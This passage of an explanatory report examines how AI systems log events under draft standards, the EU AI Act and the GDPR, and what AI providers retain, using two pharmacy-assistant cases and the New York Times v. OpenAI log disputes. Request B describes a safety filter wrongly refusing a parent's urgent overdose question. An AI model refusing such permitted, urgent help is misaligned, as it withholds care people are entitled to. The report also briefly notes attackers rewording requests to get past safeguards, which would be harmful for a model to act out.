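The European draft defines an event as a change in a state or in a set of circumstances. A note adds that this includes an expected change that does not occur. The public text never mentions refusals, but the note fits request B well because the parent expected an answer and did not get one.

On this reading, a refusal is an event even if the provider returns a success code. A request with no logged outcome is also an event, as is a database search that should have returned a current leaflet but didn't. An ordinary program writes a log entry when some code runs, so it can easily miss something that fails to happen. To record such an event, the harness needs a rule about what should happen and by when, such as an outcome for every request within 60 seconds.

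The definition alone doesn't oblige anyone to log refusals, because the provider still selects events according to their risks and the purposes of logging. A provider that sees every refusal as the safe choice may decide not to log refusals, but one that lists "an urgent medical question goes unanswered" as a hazardous situation would have a strong reason to log request B, since the delay could harm the child. The draft also doesn't specify whose expectation counts. A parent asking about an overdose expects an answer, while the filter's designers expect it to block the question.

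### How a standard gains legal weight

Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a harmonised European standard has a legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, and national bodies then comment and vote on the drafts. If the Commission accepts the finished standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a system built to the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

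Suppose the AI Act classed the pharmacy's assistant as high-risk and an authority inspected its logs. Without a harmonised standard, the pharmacy would have to show directly that its logs satisfied Article 12. If it could show that it had followed such a standard, an authority that disagreed would have to explain why the logs still fell short. An annex to the European draft matches the draft's clauses to parts of the Act, and the presumption covers only those parts, so good logs would not create a presumption that the assistant's answers were accurate.

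The drafts don't yet give providers a presumption of conformity. If the final European standard leaves uncertainty scores and leaflet editions to each provider's risk analysis, a provider could have that presumption without logging either. Which events the standard requires providers to log therefore matters more than its voluntary status suggests.

### The fields OpenTelemetry defines

OpenTelemetry leaves less to interpretation, because its conventions specify the name and data type of each field. With invented values, the main fields for request A would be as follows, where "opt-in" marks those that stay empty by default:

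| Field | Recorded by default? | Entry for request A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gen_ai.request.model and gen_ai.response.model | Yes | Name requested and dated version that answered |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | Yes | "stop" |
| gen_ai.data_source.id | Yes, where applicable | Leaflet database |
| gen_ai.retrieval.documents | Opt-in | Leaflet 0417 and its relevance score |
| gen_ai.input.messages | Opt-in | Full prompt with three leaflet passages |
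| gen_ai.output.messages | Opt-in | The wrong answer |
| gen_ai.evaluation.score.value | Only if someone evaluates the answer | 0.00 |

By default, the trace would show that the assistant had searched the leaflet database but not which leaflet it found. With every option turned on, an investigator could read the leaflet passage in the prompt, but the conventions have no standard field for the leaflet's edition. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the full list of fields, includes a prompt name and an agent version but no prompt version, so the pharmacy would have to record "version 14" of its standing instructions in a custom field.

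The list has no field for log probabilities either. The nearest place for an uncertainty score is the evaluation event in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, which records a metric's name, a score, a label and an explanation. OpenTelemetry includes the label because a score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another. The pharmacy could log "SemanticEntropy" with a score of 0.00, but it would have to put the calibration data and threshold in the explanation or add its own fields.

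The event seems better suited to the pharmacists' later reviews. A reviewer can mark an answer "incorrect" weeks afterwards, and the response identifier links that mark to the original answer. The pharmacy needs these outcomes to check its calibration.

Refusals have no field of their own. The finish reasons field takes text, and its definition gives "stop" and "length" as examples but doesn't list agreed values. For request B, a library could copy Anthropic's "refusal" into this field. The library would instead record a block in Google's newer interface under error.type, and it would usually record a refusal that the model writes itself with the finish reason "stop". An analyst who counted refusals in only one field would get a different total for each provider, even if all the filters behaved identically.

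### Refusals that disappear in sampling

To save money, many companies keep only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry lists fields that can help decide which traces to keep and that should be available when a span begins, including the operation, the provider and the requested model. The list leaves out the finish reason, which nobody knows until the model stops.

If the pharmacy kept a random tenth of its traces and chose them as each trace started, it would keep about five of the day's 52 refusals, and the trace for request B would have a 90% chance of being lost. If it chose after each trace ended, it could keep every refusal and a tenth of the rest, but it would have to store all the traces temporarily.

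The conventions partly address this for message content. If a deployer keeps the text in a separate store, the library should send it there even for traces that sampling drops. The conventions don't yet specify a common way to record the link between a span and the stored text, so each deployer has to invent one, and an outside investigator has to learn how it works.

### Conventions that are still changing

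According to Greptime (2026), a database company, OpenTelemetry set up a working group on generative AI in April 2024. The group first covered only calls to language models, then added agents, tools, message content and evaluations. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for its generative AI conventions on May 5, and 123 issues were open there in late May. OpenTelemetry's website notice *Moved* directs readers to the new repository because the project no longer maintains the old page. TrueFoundry (2026), a software company, found that on August 21 the repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release.

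The changes affect old logs. The field for the provider's name used to be gen_ai.system and is now gen_ai.provider.name. Libraries that followed version 1.36 or earlier should keep using their old format by default, until a developer switches to the new one. Two parts of the pharmacy's system could log the same fact under different names on the same day, and a search for one name would miss the records stored under the other. The pharmacy should store the version of the conventions with each trace.

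It would be a mistake to wait for a stable version, because nobody can recover a leaflet passage that the pharmacy never stored. The pharmacy can change field names later, although this is tedious.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), standard 42001, covers how organisations of any size manage AI. It became a European standard in March 2026. One of its controls has the organisation decide when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use. A certificate under 42001 can show that an organisation has a process for making these decisions, but it doesn't guarantee that the logs contain any particular field.

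SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is more specific. Under it, an audit record should establish what happened, when and where it happened, the source of the event, its outcome and who or what was involved. Organisations can add fields. "Source" here means the origin of the event, such as a user or a program, not the document behind an answer. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, does not prescribe a log format.

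### How the standards compare

In the table, "explicit" means the standard names a field, trigger or required record for the purpose. "Possible" means a more general provision could cover it, and "absent" means no provision does. The entries for ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 are based on the standards' public parts, so the paid text could change them. Narrower formats, such as W3C's PROV-DM for provenance and Kamimura's draft for refusals, cover single topics in more detail.

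| Standard | Uncertainty | Provenance | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Explicit for out-of-domain input; possible for confidence in an answer | Possible, as use of stored or external data | Possible, as the outcome of a user request |
| prEN 18229-1 | Possible, as a change in the accuracy of predictions | Explicit for remote biometric identification; possible elsewhere | Possible, as an expected change that did not occur |
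| OpenTelemetry | Possible, as an evaluation result; absent for log probabilities | Explicit for retrieved documents, but opt-in; absent for their edition | Possible, as a finish reason or error |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Possible, if the organisation chooses | Possible, if the organisation chooses | Possible, if the organisation chooses |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Possible, as an added field | Possible, as an added field | Possible, as the outcome of an event |

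## How long must logs be kept, and when must they be deleted?

EU law partly determines how long the pharmacy keeps its records of the two requests. The AI Act will require organisations that provide or deploy high-risk AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, but its logging duties don't bind anyone yet and may never apply to the pharmacy's assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires organisations to delete personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, once they no longer need it. The GDPR covers most of what the pharmacy logs today.

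### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be designed so that it can automatically record events over its lifetime. It must be able to record events that concern risks, substantial modifications, and monitoring by providers and deployers, a list that the European draft standard repeats. The article doesn't mention prompts, sources, confidence scores or refusals, so a provider has to work out which of these serve the listed purposes.

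Article 19, which Holistic AI reproduces on its website, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the compliance guide *Record keeping*. If a harm could take a year to appear, keeping logs for only six months may not suit the system's purpose.

Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, and an organisation that rents a model may not control all the logs. If the pharmacy puts the assistant into service under its own name, it may be both provider and deployer, and the company behind the model is then only a supplier. In request B, that supplier holds the reply its filter withheld. Article 19 would not oblige it to keep the reply for the pharmacy, so the pharmacy would have to arrange this by contract. Article 25(4) of the Act requires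 the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of that duty to the infringements that can lead to a fine.

### A common mistake about the minimum fields

Article 12(3) lists four fields that only remote biometric identification systems must log. It identifies these systems by reference to "point 1 (a), of Annex III", so a reader who doesn't look that up can easily mistake the four fields for a minimum that applies to every high-risk system.

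BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance guide, makes this mistake. It also changes one of the fields, requiring a log of the input data that led to a search, where the Act requires the input data that led to a match. In a railway station, following the guide would mean storing the face of every passer-by instead of just the faces that matched the watchlist.

The mistake could also mislead the pharmacy. A team working from the four fields might log the name of the leaflet database and the customer's question and assume that was enough, but neither would show which edition of the leaflet the search returned.

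### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates depend on why a system counts as high-risk:

| System | Examples | Logging duties apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III | Hiring, credit scoring, remote biometric identification | From December 2, 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws in Annex I | Medical devices that need outside assessment | From August 2, 2028 |
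| High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date | Any of the above | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | A benefits office's scoring tool | By August 2, 2030, even for older systems |

The rule in the third row could exempt many systems for years. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, so a provider that replaces the underlying model will have to decide whether the change goes beyond what it originally planned and assessed.

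These duties don't apply to most general chatbots, because answering questions is not a use listed in Annex III. The Act requires many chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but that rule doesn't require a log.

The pharmacy's assistant is a borderline case. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, and someone could ask such a system the question in request B. But the classification depends on the provider's intended use, and the pharmacy intends its assistant to answer questions about medicines.

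Medical device law is the more likely route to high-risk status. An assistant that only finds leaflets is probably not a medical device, but one intended to tell a particular patient whether to combine lithium and ibuprofen might be. Medical device software that informs treatment decisions generally needs outside assessment, and that requirement would make the assistant high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system intended solely for user assistance does not perform a safety function. The pharmacy couldn't rely on that alone, because a system that is itself a medical device can be high-risk without being a safety component of anything else. The Commission can limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the logging duty for medical devices may change before August 2028.

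Authorities can require longer storage in particular cases, and courts can suspend deletion. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office can order a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers AI systems built by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, so it is more likely to cover a model company's own chatbot than the pharmacy's assistant.

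### What the GDPR requires of a log

An organisation needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including storage. If the assistant were high-risk, the pharmacy could cite its legal obligation under the AI Act. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a similar approach to the Digital Services Act (DSA) in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It accepted that online platforms' duty to protect minors can justify processing personal data if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. But it said platforms should not rely on that duty alone to store a user's age permanently after an age check. By analogy, the AI Act could justify keeping a log without justifying every field in it or keeping it indefinitely.

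Since the assistant is probably not high-risk, the pharmacy would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern training data but set out the same general test. The organisation must pursue a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's interests and rights must not outweigh it. Finding dangerous answers is clearly a legitimate interest. Keeping the full text of every conversation is harder to justify as necessary, because a sample may be enough for debugging. Customers' interests may also outweigh the pharmacy's, since many would not expect a shop to keep a record of their psychiatric medication for years.

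Health data needs a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR. Request A certainly contains health data, since lithium is mainly a treatment for bipolar disorder. Even a question about ibuprofen alone could count as health data. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in *Lindenapotheke* that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even without a prescription. The available exceptions include explicit consent, care by professionals bound by secrecy, certain public health purposes and legal claims. None fits a general log easily, because customers can withdraw consent, a chatbot is not a professional bound by secrecy, the public health exception needs a basis in law, and most conversations never lead to a claim.

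Data minimisation limits what the pharmacy can record, and storage limitation limits how long it can keep the data. The GDPR doesn't set a specific period, so the pharmacy has to choose one for each purpose and be able to defend it. A single period for the whole trace is hard to justify if engineers need the text for two weeks and auditors need the model version for two years.

Customers can also ask for a copy of their data, which the pharmacy must normally provide within a month. This right is a reason to keep good logs, because the customer in request A could use it to obtain a record of the wrong answer as evidence. It is less clear whether the pharmacy would have to disclose which edition of the leaflet it used, because the leaflet isn't about the customer. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in *Pankki S*, a case about a Finnish bank, that people can also find out when and why staff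 consulted their data. The pharmacy therefore needs a record of who opens its logs, and that record contains personal data too.

A customer can demand erasure when the pharmacy no longer needs the data, or when the customer has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains. The pharmacy can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The mere possibility of a lawsuit is unlikely to be enough, since it would justify keeping everything. A complaint from the customer in request A would be a much better reason.

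The customer may instead want the trace kept. Under Article 18, someone who needs data for a legal claim can ask an organisation to keep it even when the organisation no longer needs it. A customer who falls ill after taking ibuprofen with lithium could use this to stop the pharmacy from deleting the trace, provided the request arrives before the retention period ends.

Erasure also has to include copies, such as a sentence about ibuprofen and lithium in the assistant's memory. Deleting only the conversation would leave that health data behind, so the pharmacy should delete the conversation and the memory entry together.

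### When a coded log is still personal data

Replacing a customer's name with a code is pseudonymisation. The pharmacy can still link the code to the account, so the log remains personal data for the pharmacy. The same applies to many hashes. If customer numbers have eight digits, a computer can hash all 100 million possibilities within minutes and compare the results with the log. A long prompt is much harder to guess from its hash, but anyone who has a copy of the prompt can hash it and find the match.

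The position is less simple when someone else holds the coded log. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on *EDPS v SRB*, describes a dispute that followed the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without first telling the people who had submitted them. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, and he found that the board should have informed them.

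The Court made three findings that bear on logs. First, a personal opinion is so closely linked to its author that it relates to that person, with no need to analyse its content, purpose or effects. A customer's question is not quite an opinion, but a log of free text will contain many opinions. Second, pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, because the coding may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Third, the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The pharmacy would therefore have to tell customers that it shares coded logs, even if the recipient could never work out who they are.

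The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions. *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation as that regulation does, so the ruling also guides private companies.

Whether a coded log counts as personal data thus depends on who holds it. The EDPB accepts this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comments until October 30, 2026. An independent researcher without the key might hold anonymous data if nothing else in the log identifies anyone. But digidata, in *Anonymisation After SRB*, reads the draft as applying the controller's perspective to a processor, such as a company that stores logs for the pharmacy. The pharmacy is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. On that reading, its log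 vendor couldn't treat the records as anonymous just because the pharmacy had kept the key. Free text can also identify someone to any recipient despite the coding, for example if a customer types a name or describes a rare illness.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by amending the GDPR's definition so that data would not necessarily be personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the EDPB and the Supervisor objected in a joint opinion. The Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, referred to the Court's case law and warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". In his reading, the Court made identifiability depend on the circumstances without narrowing the definition.

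In their October 2026 negotiating position, member states in the Council sided with the regulators and kept the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council also added wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and the GDPR's definition has not changed. The proposed law is separate from the Omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties.

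### Do the two laws conflict?

A duty to keep logs under the EU AI Act can seem to conflict with a duty to delete personal data under the GDPR. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act: Mapping the Interplays with the GDPR*, sees "tension and inconsistency" between the two laws in some cases, and warns that logs kept for traceability may complicate people's rights to access, correct and erase their data.

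But Article 19 of the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months "unless provided otherwise in the applicable Union or national law", and it mentions data protection law in particular. Read alone, this exception seems to give the GDPR priority where the two conflict.

The GDPR has a matching exception, under which the right to erasure doesn't apply where EU or national law requires an organisation to keep the data. Because each law has an exception for the other, the combination can be read in two ways. On one reading, six months is a legal requirement like any other, so a customer of a high-risk system can't have a log entry erased before then. On the other, Article 19 of the AI Act lets data protection law shorten the period, so the organisation has to delete an entry as soon as it no longer serves any of Article 12's purposes. The first reading seems stronger for entries that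 Article 12 clearly requires, because otherwise the minimum would hardly bind anyone whose logs concern people, while the second seems stronger for anything else an organisation logs.

Courts haven't had to choose because the duties don't apply yet. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in June 2026 that the Commission and the EDPB were still drafting joint guidelines on the two laws and could adopt a final version by the end of the year.

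An organisation can avoid much of the conflict by separating metadata from content. Article 12 requires a record of events, and a harness can record that a search happened, which leaflet it returned and which model answered without storing what the customer typed. The pharmacy could keep these events for six months or longer and delete the conversations earlier. The metadata might still be personal data, but it would reveal much less than the conversations and be easier to justify keeping.

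This doesn't work for every system. Remote biometric identification is the clearest exception, because the Act requires the log to contain the input data behind each match, such as a person's face. Text can also be indispensable when the correct response depends on what the user asked, as in request B, where metadata alone can't show whether the refusal was wrong.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about evidence and privacy, and it would exist without the AI Act. An investigator wants the full text of every conversation, but the GDPR requires a reason to keep each one. The AI Act might help a careful deployer justify keeping logs. The deployer of a high-risk system can cite a legal obligation to keep records, while the pharmacy, whose assistant is probably outside the Act, has to justify keeping the same log by its own legitimate interests.

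### Both requests, field by field

The table applies the two laws to the pharmacy's records. The last column assumes that the assistant is high-risk, which it may not be.

| Request and field | Under the GDPR | Case for keeping it under Articles 12 and 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: customer's account code | Personal data while the pharmacy can link it to an account | Weak for finding the fault, strong for warning the customer |
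| A: question and reply | Health data | Moderate; both help show the risk, but a sample might do |
| A: leaflet edition, passage and rank | Not personal once separated from the customer | Strong; they show where the wrong answer came from |
| A: model version, prompt version, uncertainty score | Not personal once separated from the customer | Strong |
| A: branch and time of the stock check | Could help identify the customer | Weak for the branch, stronger for the time |
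| B: parent's question, with the child's weight | Health data about a child, and information about two adults | Strong; nothing else shows that the refusal was wrong |
| B: provider's refusal code and the stage of the block | Personal data while linked to the parent | Strong |
| B: the label "HARM_TO_OTHERS" | Personal data, and misleading about the parent | Moderate, if the pharmacist's review stays with it |
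| B: hash of the prompt | Personal data while the pharmacy can match it to the parent's question | Moderate; it links records but can't replace the text |
| B: reply that the filter withheld | The model's provider needs its own legal basis | Outside the pharmacy's control |

The most useful evidence in request A is also the least private, because the leaflet's edition, the missing warning and its place in the search results are facts about the pharmacy's database. The pharmacy can keep these facts for years if it breaks every link to the customer, and an investigator could still use them to see what went wrong.

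But breaking the link too early would do harm, because the pharmacy needs the account codes to warn everyone who received an answer based on edition 3. Lithium poisoning can take weeks to appear, so the pharmacy has a specific reason, in the customers' interest, to keep the codes for at least that long, and a reason to remove them afterwards.

No such separation is possible for Request B, because the pharmacist who reviews the refusal has to read the parent's question. The pharmacy should therefore arrange the review soon after the refusal. Once the pharmacist has recorded that the question was legitimate, the review, the refusal code and the time may be enough to measure the filter's errors, and the pharmacy can delete the text unless someone has complained. It should keep the record of the events, because otherwise a lawful deletion would leave the same gap in the log as a cover-up.

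The parent could also object that the label "HARM_TO_OTHERS" is false. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected. Adding the pharmacist's finding would correct the record and preserve the evidence of the filter's mistake, whereas deleting the label would hide the mistake.

### Rules outside the EU

Other legal systems also set minimum periods, but for different reasons and different records:

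| Rule | Whom it covers | Record | Minimum period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US: HIPAA Security Rule | Health care providers, insurers and their contractors | Written policies, and required records of actions and assessments | 6 years |
| US: SEC Rule 17a-4 | Securities brokers and dealers | Business communications | 3 years, the first 2 easily accessible |
| California: employment regulations | Employers | Data from automated decision systems | 4 years |
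| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operators | Network logs | 6 months |
| China: AI labelling measures | Providers that supply AI content without a visible label | Logs that include who received the content | 6 months |

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires organisations to be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information. It doesn't explicitly say whether its six-year retention period for required documentation covers these activity logs, and US lawyers disagree about whether it does. The law also sets no general deadline for deletion, so a US pharmacy chain would have more reason to worry about who could read request A than about keeping it too long.

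US health law also defines anonymous data differently. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, observes that the purpose of de-identifying data is legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. One of HIPAA's two methods requires removing 18 types of identifier, including account numbers and all dates more precise than a year. Compliance is easy to check, but a trace of request A without its full date couldn't show whether the customer asked before or after the pharmacy received the corrected leaflet.

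The securities rule is stricter about the form of the record. Brokers must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can alter, or keep an audit trail of every change and deletion. If a broker's chatbot answers clients' questions about their investments, its replies would probably count as business communications. The broker would then have to keep the full text, which the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require even for most high-risk systems.

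California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to a crisis service. The report may not contain personal information, and an operator can meet this duty with a counter instead of stored conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the pharmacy's assistant. But a similar rule for medical refusals would show how often requests like B occur without anyone storing the questions.

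China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata that identify the provider and the item. A provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if it makes the user responsible for labelling and keeps a log, including the recipient's details, for at least six months. Like the GDPR, China's Personal Information Protection Law also limits how long personal data can be kept. It allows only the shortest period necessary, unless another law sets a different one, so Chinese operators, like European ones, have to reconcile deletion with fixed minimums.

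## What do AI companies keep, and who else gets to see it?

Within these legal limits, AI companies choose how long to keep data, and this determines whether the provider still has its part of the record when the pharmacy, a court or the police ask for it.

### Retention periods

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Gemini*. An API is the interface that a deployer such as the pharmacy uses to send requests to a rented model.

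| Product | Normal period | What can last longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats already de-identified; chats needed for security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Until deleted, or a period of at least 90 days that the employer sets | Chats needed for security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Data needed by law or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
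| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Chats used for training, up to 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years; their classifier scores, up to 7 years |
| Claude for Work | Until deleted, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats and scores, as above |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Flagged requests and scores, as above |
| Gemini app | 18 months by default | Chats that human reviewers have seen, up to 3 years |

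The three-year figure comes from the March 2025 version of Google's privacy notice, which also gave a 72-hour retention period for chats when the user turns activity saving off. Terms.Law listed both periods in an automated assessment of Google's terms in June 2026. In its May 2026 notice, Google says it still uses chats made with activity saving off to protect users and the public, with help from human reviewers.

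Some data can remain after a user deletes a chat. Google stores reviewed chats separately from the user's account, so they remain when the user deletes their account activity. Anthropic stops using a deleted chat for future training but cannot remove it from models it has already trained. ChatGPT users who saved a file to their library have to delete it there as well.

For the pharmacy, the API rows matter most. OpenAI keeps its 30-day logs to detect abuse. They can contain prompts, replies and the outputs of its classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "violence"). Some OpenAI features also need to store data to work. OpenAI's newer interface for model calls keeps each response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, and its service for saved conversations keeps them until someone deletes them. A pharmacy that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, or through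 the version that Google manages, has to check the cloud company's terms instead, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* names the cloud company as the one that processes the data.

If the customer in request A falls ill in the sixth week, the provider will probably have deleted its copy after thirty days, and only the pharmacy's own log can show what the model received. The provider could keep request B much longer because a filter blocked it. If the provider were Anthropic, and the block counted as a flag for violating its usage policy, the company could keep the parent's question for two years and the score for seven.

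### What zero data retention leaves out

Some business customers sign a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after processing them. The agreement binds only the provider, so the pharmacy could sign one and still log every conversation itself.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have to approve the customer first, and both attach exceptions:

| Exception | OpenAI | Anthropic |
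| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier results | Excludes "customer content"; less clear about results derived from it | Keeps them |
| Legal duties | Keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse for manual review | Keeps what the law requires |
| Suspected misuse | Can withdraw the arrangement for particular models after written notice, then keep and read flagged content | Can store content where needed to combat misuse or harm |
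| Features that need storage | Uploaded files, batches, saved conversations and others | Only some features qualify |
| Most capable models | Offers zero retention, with added automated checks | Requires 30 days, with temporary exceptions |

The last row shows a disagreement. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required customers who use the company's most capable models to let it store their conversations for 30 days. Anthropic argues that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. For example, an attacker may reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the company records each access in a log that it says the reviewers cannot alter.

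OpenAI accepts the argument about patterns but not the conclusion. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, in which automated checks compare related requests while the text stays on computers the customer controls. In a second version, OpenAI stores the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a suspected problem, unless the customer chooses to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's on the day of the announcement.

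Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Its *Covered Models* describes a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage and is due to roll out in phases from fall 2026. Until then, some eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for their own internal business applications, which would presumably exclude an assistant that answers the public's questions.

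Withholding the text from the provider makes a wrong flag harder to correct. Suppose OpenAI's automated checks wrongly marked the parent in request B as a risk. Nobody at OpenAI could read the question and see the mistake, so the pharmacy would have to show them the question to get the decision reversed. If the filter had blocked a finished reply, zero retention would leave no copy of it, because the provider would have deleted it and the pharmacy would never have received it.

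### The order to keep deleted chats

Whether a provider can keep its promise to delete data also depends on the courts. On December 27, 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other news publishers followed. The publishers complain that OpenAI used their articles in training and that ChatGPT reproduces them in its answers. ChatGPT's output logs are the best evidence of how often it reproduces them.

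In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to make OpenAI preserve log data containing their work. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to save only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content. On May 13, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order therefore covered chats that users had deleted, most of which had nothing to do with newspapers.

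OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and said that it conflicted with the company's privacy commitments to its users. OpenAI argued that the publishers were guessing they might find something useful. The publishers argued that the logs were relevant because OpenAI had told the public such copying was "a rare bug", and nobody could test this claim on logs that no longer existed.

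The order applied to personal ChatGPT accounts, small business accounts and API customers without zero data retention, but exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. A pharmacy using an OpenAI model on ordinary terms could have promised its customers that OpenAI would delete their questions after 30 days. The order would have made that promise false, even though neither the pharmacy nor its customers were parties to the lawsuit.

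OpenAI says its duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. That October, it was still storing data from April to September, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data.

OpenAI said it couldn't pick out the relevant conversations, which made a narrow court order difficult. The publishers now dispute that it was ever unable to do so. A deployer that can find the log entries on one subject can offer a court those entries, but otherwise it may have to keep every user's.

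### Twenty million conversations

The second fight was over handing logs to the publishers. By OpenAI's account, the publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. They later asked for 120 million, and agreed to start with the 20 million OpenAI proposed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew these at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out its business and API customers.

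OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It offered instead to search the sample and produce the conversations involving the publishers, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Judge Wang rejected the offer and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls this an invasion of the privacy of tens of millions of people who are not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI also objects that the judge and the Times relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another case, which in its view set no precedent.

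The privacy objection is strong, since a chat can identify its author even without a name. But to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles, an expert also needs the conversations in which it didn't, and a search would have left those out. OpenAI, the party with the most to lose, would also have designed the search. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that Judge Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, given the protections in place.

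By then OpenAI had delivered a first version, in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing, and OpenAI produced a less redacted version on January 22.

### What followed in 2026

In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block copied text, so they could show what the model did without it. The order, which ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes, required both sides to agree on how to de-identify the logs.

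The logs came to light because OpenAI had collected them for its own purposes. In a motion for sanctions on July 9, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for their articles, when it already had tools that did so. They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and kept deleting some after the May 2025 order. Much of the evidence is blacked out in the public version of the motion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the Times's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, as saying OpenAI "lied" to the publishers, the public and the court.

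OpenAI denies obstructing anyone. In August, it responded that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

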